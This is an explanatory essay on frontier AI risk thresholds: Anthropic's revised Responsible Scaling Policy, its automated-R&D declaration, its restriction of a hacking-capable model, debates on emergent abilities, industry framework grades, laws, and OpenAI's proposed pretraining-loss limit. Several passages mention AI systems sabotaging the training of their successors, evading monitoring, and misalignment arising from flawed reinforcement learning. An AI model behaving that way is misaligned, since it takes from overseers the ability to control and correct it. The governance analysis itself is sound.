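If the models had crossed the line by July 15, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. At double speed, that is nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. If they had not, the November forecast came before the event, as a threshold's warning is meant to. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also had METR leave out some material, including forecasts about future models.

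Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, but they can check a forecast only against later events, and only if the company has published it. Forecasts in this field have also been badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company relying on such forecasts could easily have seen no reason to act. Anthropic could make its own forecasts easier to judge by putting its expected scores and dates under seal and releasing them once the models exist.

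The announcement was easy to miss because it was a sentence in an amended prospectus. Two days later, Zinner found no mention of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. As a signal to governments and the public, it fell far short of the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Hacking without a threshold

Two of the six tripwire capabilities that Karnofsky proposed in 2024 concerned hacking. Anthropic's policy at that time listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no threshold for it. The company removed the reference to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

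In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

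Anthropic did not then add a hacking threshold. The July policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated R&D. When Zinner checked the policy page in mid-November, the newest entry was the August risk report, so the policy had apparently not been revised since July.

This case suggests that a company can act without a threshold. Anthropic noticed the danger and held back a product even though no threshold had been crossed. By June 9 it had publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay of about two months gave the company time to prepare, which is the purpose of a pause.

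But Anthropic held the model back after training it, when the ability already existed and a thief could have stolen the weights. With a buffered threshold for hacking, it might have started building safeguards sooner. Even then, a developer that relied on the trend would have started too late. If it needed nine months to build its safeguards and began nine months before the trend was due to reach the danger level, a model seven months ahead of the trend would have left it only two months.

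### Jumps and trends

Researchers had earlier disputed how often abilities improve faster than the trend predicts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

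Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model gets credit only if all five digits of its answer are right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

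Smooth underlying progress helps forecasting, provided that evaluators can find a measure that shows it. But harm often does come all at once. An attack that needs twenty steps in a row succeeds 12 percent of the time if each step works 90 percent of the time, and 54 percent if each works 97 percent of the time. An evaluator who tracks individual steps may see only a modest improvement when the number of successful attacks has more than quadrupled.

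The evidence from 2026 suggests a mixture of a one-time jump and faster progress. Mowshowitz writes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models that METR added do not fit that account. The forum user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data quite well. With so few models, it is hard to choose between such accounts. Epoch AI has compared seven kinds of curve in its work on whether progress has accelerated, including a straight line, a line with a break and an exponential.

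A buffer can absorb a jump in capability only if it is larger than the jump. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It had already found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, but considered the risk minimal while capabilities still improved fairly smoothly with scale.

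## Who sets the thresholds, and what happens when one is reached?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set their own risk thresholds. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide at what point a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It would monitor how close its models were to that point, explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It would also take input on the threshold from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

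According to the UK government, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. It also announced that 27 countries would develop shared thresholds and agree on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. But the companies had to publish their own frameworks by early 2025, and each could decide how much to involve its government, because the commitments called for government involvement "as appropriate".

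### What the companies wrote

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

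Stelling and colleagues found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could lower standards across the industry.

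The scoring standard was demanding. SaferAI adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an earlier paper whose first author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

Even the top scorer's wording is imprecise. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower biological and chemical threshold is AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". As in 2025, the policy puts no number on "significantly", and it gives none for the damage either. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without adopting any legal definition.

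Another threshold concerns sabotage, such as an AI system tampering with the training of its successor. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic could reach this threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing model more access. A test of the model's abilities would not reveal that, and reasonable people could disagree about how much access is extensive.

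Anthropic says it could not have been more precise because AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its first RSP had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic later said it had been trying "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation.

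The same freedom to revise lets a company lower its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which at least lets outsiders see its reasons.

### Confidence without numbers

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticizes the companies for writing as though they knew what their models could do. The paper reviews five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, but the three speak only for themselves.

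As part of their method, they restore words they think the companies left out. For example, where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they would have written models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks. Like Barnett and Thiergart, they stress that a test shows only the least a model can do.

They also found a contradiction in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company promised to make a compelling case that any threats it had not examined posed no substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough.

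Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including risks nobody has thought of, and to say how much risk they would accept. Suppose evaluators see a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and their tests miss a dangerous model one time in five but never flag a safe one. If the tests find no danger, the chance is still about 2 percent. The company would then have to stop if it had promised to stop at 1 percent, but not if it had promised to stop at 5 percent. A framework that records only "below the threshold" doesn't show how much risk the company chose to accept.

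The initial 10 percent would be a guess, and a company that wants to go ahead might guess low. Collman and colleagues accept that people would dispute the numbers, and they see this as part of the reason to publish them.

### A reason not to declare

A company that sets its own thresholds usually also decides whether its models have reached them. Under Anthropic's old policy, deciding that they had could seriously disrupt the company's own work. People at the company generally understood that its higher thresholds for weapons and AI research would require it to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as drastically. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds in that time.

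In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked these capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. He was in a good position to know, but he had also led the rewrite of the policy and was citing this pressure to argue for the rewrite.

Collman and colleagues suspect that the whole industry has this problem, because they expect that an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist. They argue from incentives and do not identify a case in which a company knowingly denied that a model had crossed a threshold.

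The strength of the incentive depends on how much a declaration would burden the company. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were needed, at a time when it was able to implement them. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it declared that it had met the automated-R&D threshold. Both decisions are consistent with the idea that a company admits a crossing more readily when the burden is small, but two decisions by one company are weak evidence. If this idea is right, attaching more severe consequences to a threshold does more to reduce the danger but makes an honest declaration less likely.

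### The policy of February 2026

Anthropic chose milder consequences for reaching a threshold. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
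| Help for expert-backed teams with weapons worse than any seen before | Extend ASL-3-strength safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit such sabotage |
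| Automated R&D | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states, company insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead and no longer commits unilaterally to security against state-level theft. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, the officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously.

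Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports must cover any internal models that add significant risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. For now, a "highly capable" model is one that meets the automated-R&D threshold.

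Anthropic still has a duty to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong safety argument. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match them. It has no duty to wait in the more likely situation, where rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless.

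Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's review but speak only for themselves, disliked the change at first. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause could have shocked governments into acting, which a report admitting high risk probably would not do. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

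They later came to see the policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company produced in a structured way. But they describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

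Some people accused Anthropic of making the old commitment look more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression, but notes that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The history of the escape clause gives the critics some support, because Anthropic promised considerably more in the first RSP, in 2023, than it offered later. According to GovAI, the first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

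### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly built on the companies' frameworks rather than replacing them. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also report on catastrophic risk every quarter, according to GovAI.

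The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office Safety and Security Reports and a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. GovAI counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws that have also drawn on the companies' frameworks.

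The company still writes the framework, including its thresholds, and the government learns what the company plans and how it judges the risk. The EU's criteria somewhat limit what the company can choose. California penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones that are hard to break. Anthropic's enforceable promises may also differ from its better-known ones, because it has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

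Anthropic itself argues in its February policy that outside bodies, rather than the companies, should probably decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

### A shared limit on training

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit that would not depend on each company's own list of dangers. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss.

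Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Researchers measure the model's loss on text it has not seen by taking the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token, then averaging the results. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as the number of equally likely options the model is, in effect, guessing between.

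The main proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) is that developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The milestone might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

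If the logarithms are natural, a model at that level gives the correct next token a probability of about 50 percent (as a geometric average), and the whole range is about one percentage point wide. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's results from tests on its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's range at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

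The acceleration could be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it and that OpenAI admits it used little test data. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers could therefore use a loss limit to stop before they reach an unknown danger, but they can't use it to work out which safeguards to build.

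Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily evade the limit by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining alone would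 also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a sentence equally well but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, the second model's loss per token is a quarter lower. Comparing loss per token directly would therefore put the second model much closer to the limit.

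Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, believe that a neutral party could solve this with a shared test set. They work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wants it to be much slower. They agree that companies could game the perplexity limit, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and could catch up quickly once it was lifted. They would still support the limit because it would gain some time and establish a standard that people could improve.

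凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would track three more measures alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. But Anthropic and METR struggled to measure research speed in the autumn, and developers would still have to agree on a limit for each measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

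### A legal speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines American legislation to slow AI companies down. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. The developer would no longer have the final decision, because the government could block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

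Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

A waiting period avoids part of the difficulty with thresholds because it starts when training ends, without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous. Someone still has to decide which models are capable enough to require one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day waiting period for each model that "advances the frontier", and that for now it will decide for itself which models qualify.

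Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks as a precaution, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay under its own policy.

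Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the proposals but estimates that they would cause little delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the last estimate is slightly too low, and all three depend on a speculative model of AI development.

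Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, resuming slowly if China seemed determined to race. He doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks it would take many years, which is far longer than the American lead over China.

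Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.
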